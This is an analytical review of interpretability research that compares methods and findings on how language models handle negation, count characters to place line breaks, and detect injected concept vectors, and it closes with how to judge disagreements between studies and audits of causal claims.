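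Language models often get simple negations wrong, for example by completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigates why, using 648 pairs of prompts built from 162 questions and four templates. One prompt in each pair is negated, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The other is affirmative, with "indeed" in place of "not". The two prompts have different right answers, such as "dog" for the negated one and "frog" for the affirmative one.

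The researchers compared each model's scores (logits) for these two words. Six models of roughly 7 billion parameters scored the right word higher on 92 to 97% of the affirmative prompts but on only 45 to 58% of the negated ones, which is close to chance. Negation still moved the logit difference towards the right word in at least 95% of pairs in every model. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 4 on the affirmative prompt and by 1 on the negated one, "not" has reduced the lead, but the model still gives the wrong answer.

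Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model could process the negation. In suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians, much as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit lower the score of a name. In construction, the model builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes words such as "mammal".

### Switching off attention in the late layers

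The first experiment tested whether something late in the model was overriding the negation. Zhou and colleagues introduced a method called attention sink ablation, which lets a head at a given position attend only to that position and to the first token, the usual attention sink. This amounts to an attention knockout of every other position, so the head can no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt.

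Using these two tokens is meant to keep the model close to its normal state. On these prompts, heads at the final position already gave them 64 to 80% of their attention on average, depending on the model. But the change is much larger for a head that attends mostly to "amphibian", so the average doesn't show that the method makes only a small change to the heads that matter.

Zhou and colleagues sank all the heads from a starting layer through the last layer, and varied the starting layer. They compared the results with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector directly into scores for output words and so skips every later layer. The table gives each method's best percentage accuracy on negated prompts.

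| Model | Unchanged | Late attention sunk | Sunk from layer | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 | 53.6 |
| Mistral | 45.2 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 | 59.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 | 59.6 |

Removing late attention helped all six models, so something in those layers must favour the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues call the responsible heads shortcut heads, because they seem to promote words that often occur near "amphibian" whether or not the sentence negates it. The gains are probably a little high, since the researchers chose the best layer on the same prompts they used for scoring. About a third of Llama's answers were still wrong after the removal.

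The logit lens helped Llama much less than sinking did. The lens skips the late MLPs as well as the late heads, and later steps of the study suggest that some of those MLPs help produce the right answer.

Training checkpoints of OLMo 2 gave further evidence of a systematic bias. Although the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage, its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training before rising and levelling off. Guessing alone would not explain why accuracy first fell below chance.

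### Following "not" to the final position

Zhou and colleagues next traced the part of the model that gets negation right. They began at the last token of the negated phrase, "amphibian" in this example. At each layer, they reduced its vector to two dimensions with principal component analysis and trained a linear classifier to tell negated prompts from affirmative ones. By layer 4, the classifier was almost perfect on held-out prompts.

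The token embedding of "amphibian" is the same in both prompts, so attention heads in the first few layers must have brought in the difference. But the classifier only had to distinguish "not" from "indeed" a word or two earlier, and a head that copies nearby words could be enough for that. The classifier's result doesn't show that the model uses the information at "amphibian", and the study intervened only at the final position.

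Zhou and colleagues used those interventions to locate the layers that bring the negation to the end of the prompt, sinking attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In Llama, accuracy dropped sharply when the window was centred near layer 14 and rose when it was near layer 17. Sinking attention in much later layers made little difference. For this test, they averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers so that the result wouldn't depend on one word such as "dog".

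They also used a form of path patching. While running the model on the negated prompt, they replaced the attention outputs of a few layers with those from the affirmative prompt, kept the other layers' attention patterns fixed, and counted how often the model switched to the wrong answer. The results again pointed to the middle layers in both Llama and Mistral.

Each intervention compensates for a weakness in the other. Sinking the heads near layer 14 also removes whatever they bring in about "animal", so the drop in accuracy may not be specific to negation. Patching keeps "animal" and changes only what differs between the prompts, but it adds evidence for "frog", which could flip the answer even if those layers had carried nothing useful. Since both methods pick out similar layers, the most likely explanation is the loss of information about negation. Both methods act on whole attention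 layers, so they don't identify individual negation heads or shortcut heads.

### What the middle layers write

To see what these layers contribute, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 at the final position. When the prompt contained "not gas", the attention output promoted "solid". It promoted "America" for places not in Asia and "inland" for places not near the ocean.

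They recorded the ten most promoted words at each layer and used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to identify those related to "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase. It found at least one for more than 80% of prompts. Among the words whose scores the layers lowered most, it found at least one related to Y for more than 30% of prompts. For example, when Y was "Europe", the outputs lowered the scores of "Europeans" and "european". Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14 in Llama, where the interventions had the largest effect.

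Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction. The finding that the middle layers promote alternatives is well supported, but the comparison of 80% with 30% is weak evidence that construction matters more. A prompt counts if any of 90 words matches (ten from each of nine layers). The annotator's instructions also allowed loose matches, including "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Far more words are compatible with "not in Asia" than name something Asian, so matches for promotion are easier to find. The percentages also don't measure how much either mechanism changes the final score.

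The last step looked for MLPs that turn "solid" into an actual answer. With $u$ for the unembedding vectors of the two candidate answers, Zhou and colleagues scored each component's output $m$ by how much more it favoured the right answer on the negated prompt than on the affirmative one:

$$\text{score} = (m_{\text{neg}} - m_{\text{aff}}) \cdot (u_{\text{dog}} - u_{\text{frog}})$$

leaving aside the final normalisation. They repeated the comparison between the ordinary negated run and one with attention sunk, and kept the MLPs that ranked in the top ten both times. These were mostly in layers 17 to 25. They then used public SAEs for Llama to split the MLP outputs into features, and scored the features in the same way.

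One feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe" on a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source. Another promoted "metal" and "silver" on a prompt asking for things that are not gases at room temperature. The researchers examined about 20 prompts, with about 50 features each, and found interpretable features that promote the answer for only 8 of them, 13 features in total. For the other prompts, the features were uninterpretable or all the attribution went to the reconstruction error. The evidence for the 13 features is also limited to attribution, because the researchers did not ablate them to test whether the answer depends on them.

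Other studies of negation agree with parts of this account. *How Language Models Compute Negation* reports that Gemma 3 and Qwen3 first combine the negation with information about the relation in the sentence, then pass the result to the final position in the middle-to-late layers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes heads and neurons that suppress the original answer, others that promote its general category, and others that favour particular alternatives. A model needs the category as well as the negation to turn "not a frog" into "some other animal", so describing the process as either construction or suppression is incomplete.

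Such findings may not generalize to other datasets. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), ablating heads such as head 11 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small made the model less sensitive to negation on the study's own prompts, but the same ablation moved the score in the opposite direction on a second dataset.

### How a model knows that a line is full

A lot of text in emails, source code and scanned books has a fixed line width. To continue it, a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, although its input is a sequence of tokens with no character counts.

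Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the task with two prompts wrapped at 50 characters. In one, the last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more, including the space, so the model should break the line. In the other prompt the atomic number is 50, and the next word, "tin", fits.

The team also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

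Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand this with probes and patching alone, partly to test whether they needed features, and made little progress. They didn't know that the model represents the current character count separately from the line width, or that it represents the width only at the line-break tokens, so they used some probes to look for a mixture of the two that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

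An attribution graph for the aluminum prompt gave the researchers an outline of the computation, which they had lacked. Its features came from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one dictionary for several layers. In the graph, features for the current position in the line and for the width of the previous line activate features for the distance to the limit. The distance features and a "say aluminum" feature together activate features that predict a line break.

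Even then, the features were hard to label. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the text that activated them did not make their differences clear. The researchers could tell the features apart only after measuring them on prose they had line-wrapped themselves, where they knew the count and width at every token.

### Ten features on one curve

Ten features track the number of characters since the last line break. One responds to roughly 35 to 55 characters and another to roughly 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts. Usually two are active at a time. This overlap suggested that the features were approximating something continuous.

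To look for it, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages lie along a twisting curve in those dimensions, and the curve looks like a helix in the first three. The ten features alone reconstruct the curve well, apart from slight kinks near each feature's direction.

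Such a curve is a feature manifold, a continuous shape in activation space where position represents the value of some quantity. A linear probe after layer 1 could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, but that doesn't mean the counts lie on a straight line, because a linear probe can also succeed on a helix by measuring height along it.

A curve in six dimensions can store 150 counts and keep neighbours distinguishable without long vectors. On a straight line, if neighbouring counts have to be at least 1 apart to be told apart despite noise, the vectors for 1 and 150 must be at least 149 apart, and very long vectors cause trouble in a transformer. Giving each count its own dimension would need 150 dimensions.

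The model builds this curve from the lengths of tokens, mostly in its first two layers. Several heads attend to the previous line break as a sink for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. One head attends to the break for about four tokens. Since a token averages about four characters, the head's output during this stretch corresponds to about 16 characters. After its attention moves away, its output corresponds to a higher count, with a correction if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at different distances. Five heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers raise this to 0.97.

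### Comparing the count with the width

A curve also makes it easy to compare two counts. In a simplified version with only two dimensions, a count of $i$ characters sits on a circle at an angle of $2i$ degrees, and a line width of $k$ sits at $2k$ degrees. If a head's QK circuit turns the count by 16 degrees, its attention score is proportional to

$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (k - i - 8)\big)$$

which is highest when exactly eight characters remain. With a width of 50, the value is 1 at a count of 42 and 0.72 at a count of 20. With a width of 60, the peak moves to 52, so the same head works for both. If the model stored each count as a single number, the score would be a multiple of $i \times k$, which keeps rising past the end of the line and has no peak to mark the boundary. The peak on the circle is broad, though. At a count of 50 the value is still 0.96, and the real curve's additional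 bends make the comparison sharper.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has heads that do much the same, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. They found one through the attribution graph and used QK attribution to identify the features it was matching. The most important feature at the current token was for a count of 35 to 50 characters, and the most important at the previous line break was for a line of 40 to 60 characters. They then trained probes for every count and width, and passed the probes' directions through the head's query and key weights. The weights aligned each count with a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full.

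The output of a single such head would be ambiguous, because it is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model uses sets of about three heads, each responding most strongly at a different distance from the limit, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. The later HeadVis study found that another head in the line-breaking mechanism, which helps measure the line width, also has other functions.

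In the final step, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. About nine-tenths of the way through the model, these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Given two random tokens from real text, one that needed a line break after it and one that didn't, this boundary ranked the first higher 91% of the time. Part of the error arises because Gurnee and colleagues used the word that came next in the text, while the model may have expected a different one.

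### Ablations, altered counts and misleading characters

To test whether the model uses this geometry, Gurnee and colleagues zero-ablated the subspace that represents the count in one early layer. The loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. Removing random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

A second test changed the count directly. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation $\mu_{42}$ for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count $c$:

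$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They also adjusted the preceding token to keep the two counts consistent, and applied the change in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace switched the model between predicting "aluminum" and breaking the line. A similar intervention on the number of characters left also changed the prediction. Because these tests replace one ordinary count with another, they are less likely than ablation to put the model in a state that would not otherwise occur.

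The third test changed the text. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some heads that usually attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attend to "@@" instead. This string appears in records of changes to source code, where the character count should start after it. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, the heads attended partly to "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

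The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same place. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. A few that are common in code, including ">>", "}}" and "||", lowered it much more. The pairs that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to lower the probability more. This is good support for the account, since the researchers predicted the error from what the heads do elsewhere. But code symbols could also make a fixed line width seem less likely, and the correlation across the 180 pairs doesn't rule that out.

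### The complexity tax

The features and the curve describe the same representation, but the features make the computation on it look more complicated. With ten features for the count and ten for the line width, one boundary head could have up to 100 interactions between the two sets. On the curve, the head turns one quantity until it lines up with the other. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complication a complexity tax. They consider the feature description correct and a real achievement, but think researchers who stop there will have a needlessly complicated understanding of the computation.

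Finding the simpler description took a lot of work and depended on knowing what varied along the curve, in this case character counts, which are easy to label automatically. Nobody knows how to place the meanings involved in the model's choice of "aluminum" on a curve, and the study relied on features alone for that part. It also doesn't explain how the model settles on a width when earlier lines have different lengths, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

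In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs represent such shapes in general. An SAE can represent the whole manifold with one small group of features, or tile it with features that each cover a short stretch, as the ten count features do. In real language models, they mostly found a mixture of the two, with many redundant features. They argue that this helps explain why features differ between training runs, since many different sets of features can tile the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues found more consistency across dictionaries of different sizes, which learned count features with similar ranges, although some features split by line width.

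A manifold also changes what to expect from ablating a single feature. Removing the feature for 35 to 55 characters moves the activation off the curve, to a place that may not correspond to any count, rather than making the model's count smaller. Bhalla and colleagues make this point about steering with single features. They propose finding groups of related features automatically, based on which ones tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. On artificial data, this recovered the manifolds they had built in. Such methods could reduce the complexity tax without requiring a researcher to guess first which quantity the features represent.

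### What open models reproduced

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tests models from five families on text wrapped at 150 characters. Line-break accuracy was 71 to 78% for Gemma 2 models but 12 to 20% for the GPT-2 family. Size doesn't explain the gap, since Pythia-410M scored 64% and the much larger GPT-2 XL scored under 20%. A plausible reason is that the more accurate models were trained on more wrapped text.

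The models that did well mostly had a similar curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, three dimensions captured 97% of the variance among the average activations, and public SAEs had features tuned to positions all along the line. Automatic labels for these features often missed this role. The position was easiest to read at layer 5 in Llama and layer 11 in Gemma 2 9B, later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. T-Tech ran no interventions. Also, because every line was wrapped at 150 characters, the number of characters used and the number left always add up to about the same total, so a probe for one could be reading the other.

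In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested its causal role by removing the three dimensions that contain it. The model's line breaks then landed much further from the right place at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions made almost no difference. This is the closest reproduction of the original ablation in an open model.

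Todd and colleagues then trained a small add-on to bring the model's activations closer to an ideal helix, without giving it the correct positions of the line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training must have improved something besides the three dimensions it targeted. The original model needs its helix, but noise in that helix isn't the main cause of its mistakes.

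The boundary heads' way of comparing counts also appears in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked the model for sentences such as one of ten words ending in "telescope". They patched in activations from prompts that asked for a shorter sentence, and found that the model stops using the length stored at the token "-word" after layer 18. Three heads in that layer produced nearly all the output that came from this token, and their output grew as the sentence neared its end.

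These heads match the current position with the target length much as the boundary heads do. When the prompt contains several random strings of equal length, the model stores that length at the end of each string. Replacing the activations there with those from shorter strings made the model predict an earlier end to the next string. In ordinary text, probes built from the layer's output were active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. This suggests that the model uses the mechanism more widely, but Dunefsky and colleagues tested it causally only in the controlled prompts.

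Not every ordered quantity has this geometry. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. Bracket depth and table columns each varied mainly along one dimension. The size of numbers varied along four or five, with no clear order along them. Patching these subspaces disrupted what probes could read from them, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether this changed the models' answers.

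### What each method contributed

Features mattered far more to the line-breaking study than to the negation study. Without the attribution graph, Gurnee and colleagues would probably have continued to probe for the wrong quantities. If Zhou and colleagues had left out the SAE step, they would have lost some examples of how "solid" becomes "metal", but the evidence for layers 14 and 17 would be the same. They probably needed features less because they had a contrasting prompt for every question and knew where the answer had to appear, so they could patch without first learning what the model represented. Dunefsky and colleagues were in a similar position because their prompts state the target length at a known token. They also had the earlier line-breaking study to suggest what to look for.

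Interventions, by contrast, revealed more in the negation study than in the line-breaking study. Without them, someone studying negation could have read "solid" in the middle layers and "bird" in the output, and concluded that the model hadn't promoted the right idea strongly enough. Zhou and colleagues had to switch off attention in the late layers to find that other heads were counteracting it. In the line-breaking study, the graph had already suggested the main steps, and the interventions confirmed that the model used the curve.

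The line-breaking graph showed that information from the previous line break reached the boundary features, but not how the head compared the width with the current count. Attention analysis filled that gap. The negation study has no equivalent step. Zhou and colleagues didn't work out why the heads near layer 14 attend where they do, and when they sank those heads, they blocked their attention to nearly all earlier positions at once. In their account, the negated meaning moves from "amphibian" to the end of the prompt. Blocking attention to "amphibian" alone would test that route, and looking at what the heads read there could show whether "not gas" had become "solid" before they copied it.

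## What it means when methods agree or disagree

In the studies of negation and line breaking, one team chose all the methods and could plan each experiment around the results of the last. Comparing results is harder when separate teams study a behaviour with different tools, as two teams did in 2026 for a simple form of introspection. If researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's residual stream, the model can sometimes report that something has changed. One team traced this ability to features in the MLPs, and the other traced it to attention heads.

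### Two accounts of how a model detects an injected concept

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model, mainly Gemma 3 27B, can detect a concept injected into its activations. They made a vector for each concept, such as "bread", by taking the activation on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated nouns. They added four times this vector at layer 37 of 62 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A second language model judged the free-form answers. Over 500 concepts, Gemma reported an injection in 38% of the runs that had one and in none of the runs that didn't.

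To find the components responsible for detection, they replaced the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time with its average from runs without injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39% to 24%. Replacing the output of any single attention layer made little difference.

They then used transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 to look for the features involved. They picked the 200 features that most strongly raised the score of "No" relative to "Yes" and called them gates. Many gates are active by default and become less active when the injected vector is strong. Restoring the gates to their values from a run without injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Macar and colleagues call this an ablation, although it reactivates the gates. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a clean one produced false detections in up to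 25% of runs.

Evidence carriers, which are features in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the vector gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Ablating the carriers that act on the most important gate roughly doubled its activity. But each carrier has a tiny effect, and bringing detection down to 14% required removing 441,000 of them.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a different task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B a list of ten words, added a concept vector at one word in an early layer, and asked which position had changed, if any. They read the answer directly from the model's scores for the ten labels and "none". The models picked the right position on 44 to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Random vectors of the same length almost never led to a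 correct answer, so the size of the change can't explain this success.

Zou and colleagues used a training procedure to search the middle layers for the 32 heads that together most affected whether the model reported a position at all. They call these "gate heads". One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position the model names. The table shows the percentage of trials with an injection on which the models answered "none". "Clean" means the heads' outputs came from a run without injection.

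| Heads patched | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| Router heads clean | 49.3 | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| Gate heads clean | 81.5 | 60.7 | 80.7 |
| Gate heads clean, router heads from an injected run | 76.3 | 53.9 | 73.7 |

In another test, they started from a clean run and copied in gate outputs from a run with an injection at one position and router outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router's position on 38 to 40% of trials and the gate's position on 3 to 5%.

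### Why the two accounts barely conflict

Zou and colleagues criticise the transcoder study by Macar and colleagues on three grounds. Transcoders are separately trained approximations, so their features may not match the model's own computation. A language model that judges free-form answers may be unreliable. Macar and colleagues also chose components using a cutoff on attribution scores. Their study appeared about six months earlier, so it doesn't answer these criticisms, but they do say that the role of attention remains unclear.

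The criticism of transcoders applies more to the feature labels than to the interventions. The transcoders supplied the directions, but Macar and colleagues made the changes in the original model, and the result for the whole MLP in layer 45 needed no transcoder. A judge that was too generous would probably also have produced false detections in the clean runs, and there were none. The point about attribution scores is fair in general. Macar and colleagues found that ablating the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no effect on detection, but ablating the gates did.

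The head study also has a weakness in that its search selected gate heads for their effect on the rate of reports, so some effect on that rate is expected. It's still good evidence because the effect held for new words and concepts and, on validation data, random sets of heads from the same layers had a smaller effect.

Attention seems unimportant in Macar and colleagues' study and central in Zou and colleagues', probably largely because the tasks differ. Macar and colleagues added the vector where the model writes its answer, so the MLPs there could respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues added it at an earlier word, and only attention can carry information from there to the answer. Macar and colleagues also ablated one attention layer at a time, while Zou and colleagues patched heads in several layers together, which makes it harder for other heads to compensate. The studies also had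 no models in common.

Both teams found that restoring one group of components to its clean values makes a model deny the change. Both also found that reporting a change is partly separate from saying what or where it is. The two accounts could describe parts of one mechanism, in which gate heads bring a signal to the final position and this signal suppresses the MLP features that favour a negative answer. Neither team tested this. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 12B, so someone could patch the gate heads in that model and check whether such features become less active. Another useful test would be to inject the vector at a single earlier word in the 27B model and repeat the attention ablations. If attention then mattered, the task would explain why the two teams' results differ.

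### How to tell one kind of disagreement from another

Two studies often differ in several respects at once, and changing these one at a time shows which one matters. Matching the task and the model comes first, because if the results then agree, the studies were not in conflict. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how small networks learn a type of algebra. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

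Two teams studying the same task may describe it in different units, one in features and the other in heads. To check whether they have found the same route, researchers can patch the heads and see whether the features change, then hold the features fixed and patch the heads again. If the heads no longer affect the answer, their influence runs through the features. If they still do, there is a second route. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read information about a task from the population of neurons after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to that information. A search for single neurons could have missed it.

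Two ablation studies can seem to contradict each other because they replace activations with different values. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3 0.6B that affect its answers to two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%. Giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activations are nearly constant, typically about 2.5 and varying by only about 0.12 between questions. The model depends on that constant signal, but nothing suggests that the neurons carry information about a particular country. Trying both replacements on the same neurons would show whether the choice of values explains such a disagreement.

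Two teams could report entirely different sets of neurons and both be right, because more than one set can be enough to change a model's answer. Yavuz also studied questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Across three small models, Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their values from the first-step question. In 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, this made the model prefer the first-step answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

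Two separate subsets of these neurons can each change the answer, even if neither backs up the other, because the neurons' effects mostly add up. Suppose all 12 neurons together reduce Scar's lead by 6. Each half could then reduce it by 3, which is enough to change the answer if the lead is 2 but not if it is 4. Yavuz's data fit this reasoning, with separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was under 4 and in 4 of the 13 where it was larger, although Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results.

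When components are truly redundant, like the main heads and their backups in the IOI circuit, removing both sets does more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on mice. When researchers briefly silenced a motor-planning area in one hemisphere, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the pattern didn't recover before the mouse had to respond.

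A mistake is the most likely explanation when the results still differ with the same task, model, units and baseline, and joint interventions reveal no second route. Some mistakes are obvious as soon as the code runs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tried seven circuit-discovery methods from one software library, and one crashed on all 220 runs. A bug that produces believable numbers is harder to catch. Lan and colleagues recommend the random-model check that Heap and colleagues applied to SAEs, or a similar check with scrambled labels. Testing a method on a small network with a built-in mechanism is even stricter, because the researchers know the right answer.

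### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Sometimes methods disagree because the evidence fits more than one explanation, not because of a mistake or mismatch. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits inside the network computed XOR perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations.

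Different procedures can compute the same function. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same output for all four possible inputs. Interventions on the intermediate steps can rule out some procedures, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one could still pass these tests. According to the summary of these results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the number of valid explanations rose steeply with the size of the network.

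That paper found something similar in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the inputs changed but the task stayed the same, the search algorithm found structurally different circuits that were functionally interchangeable. In such a case, we can learn little about how the model does the task from a disagreement about which edges belong to the circuit.

Mahale's results are less reassuring. He used GPT-2 small and IOI prompts throughout and varied the analyst's choices, such as the search method, ablation type, metric and size cutoff. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. He reduced each circuit to a short claim about its size and whether it was mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different claims 73% of the time. In the most common claim, the circuit was mainly in early layers, and in the second most common, it was mainly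 in late ones. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges.

Using the same metric throughout lowered the figure from 73% to 59%. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and leaving size out of the claim, lowered it to 27%. So a good deal of the disagreement is about how much of the network to include. The "early" and "late" claims are also less contradictory than they sound, because the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described has heads at both depths, and each claim may capture part of it. One of the four metrics accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits because the cutoff rule rejected most circuits found with the other three.

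Mahale's discovered circuits contained some information about the model, since they led to different claims 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random sets of edges of the same size. But the circuits were not interchangeable, as their functional agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The two studies varied different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the Pythia result, though it seems to. Mahale changed the metric and the ablation, which define what counts as a circuit, and circuits that meet different standards need not behave alike. A fair comparison would vary only the inputs in GPT-2 small, or vary the metric and ablation in Pythia.

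### What agreement adds

How much a second method adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a proposed mechanism has a 50% chance of being real, and a method supports it 80% of the time if it is real and 30% of the time if it isn't. One positive result raises the probability to 73%. A positive result from a second method of the same quality, with unrelated errors, raises it to 88%. If the second method always makes the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 73%.

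Methods that use the same dictionary can share its errors. Macar and colleagues used the same set of transcoders to find gates, ablate them and draw attribution graphs, so a computation that the transcoders miss would be missing from all three. Ablating whole MLPs provides more valuable support because it doesn't rely on the transcoders, and it singled out layer 45, which contains the highest-ranked gate.

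Shared data can also make methods agree for the wrong reason. In the five-stage study of GPT-2 small, activations and ablations both supported one feature per name, but the pattern did not hold for names outside the SAE's training prompts. A shared linear approximation can have the same effect. Attribution patching and gradient-based edges in a feature graph both rely on one, so both can miss a backup component.

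Yavuz's capital-city neurons passed several checks, but all of them used zero ablation, so none could reveal that the neurons' values hardly changed from one question to the next. Zeroing random neurons had no effect, the effects of the selected neurons added up almost perfectly, and zeroing the same 12 neurons on ten new questions still cut the lead by 24%.

The evidence for the router heads is stronger because it comes from three methods that would fail in different ways. When Zou and colleagues grouped the vectors at the final position by similarity, the groups abruptly began to match the injected positions at one layer. That match alone could reflect information the model doesn't use. Patching single heads showed that one or two heads in that layer mattered most for accuracy, but that result alone could reflect general disruption. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to the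 token after a different word, Qwen named that word's position on 63% of trials, Llama on 70% and Gemma on 36%. General disruption wouldn't make a model name the exact position the researchers had chosen.

The result is weaker for Gemma, which still named the original position 28% of the time. The researchers also chose the concepts in all three tests because the models located them well, so the tests' agreement doesn't show that the same heads handle other concepts.

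If two explanations predict the same results for two methods, those results can't show which explanation is right, even if the methods have unrelated errors. For example, if two proposed circuits would each pass an ablation test and a patching test, passing both tests supports them equally. Researchers then need an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

### Audits of published claims

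Two position papers from 2026 tried to measure how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims into three levels. For a model that refuses harmful requests, they are:

- Association: certain activations predict whether the model will refuse.
- Intervention: changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
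- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where the model complied, a given change to the activations would have made it refuse.

In a comparison of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, about half of the claims could be read as belonging to a higher level than the evidence. In a typical case, a patching experiment shows that some components can change an answer, and the paper describes this as finding "the circuit", which implies that there is no other circuit.

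The result depends heavily on how one reads common verbs. Joshi and colleagues let "encodes" count as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that information is present. They acknowledge this and call the gaps potential. Their figure is better evidence that the language is ambiguous than that the conclusions are false.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to single out the proposed cause. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive route. None of the papers had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five of the ten used a score such as faithfulness in place of the missing assumptions, and three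 more did so to some extent.

One person did the coding, and the papers were not a random sample. Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers, and again found no section on assumptions. But these coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They couldn't have found such a section in the main text, so the result is very weak evidence that the papers lacked one. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders.

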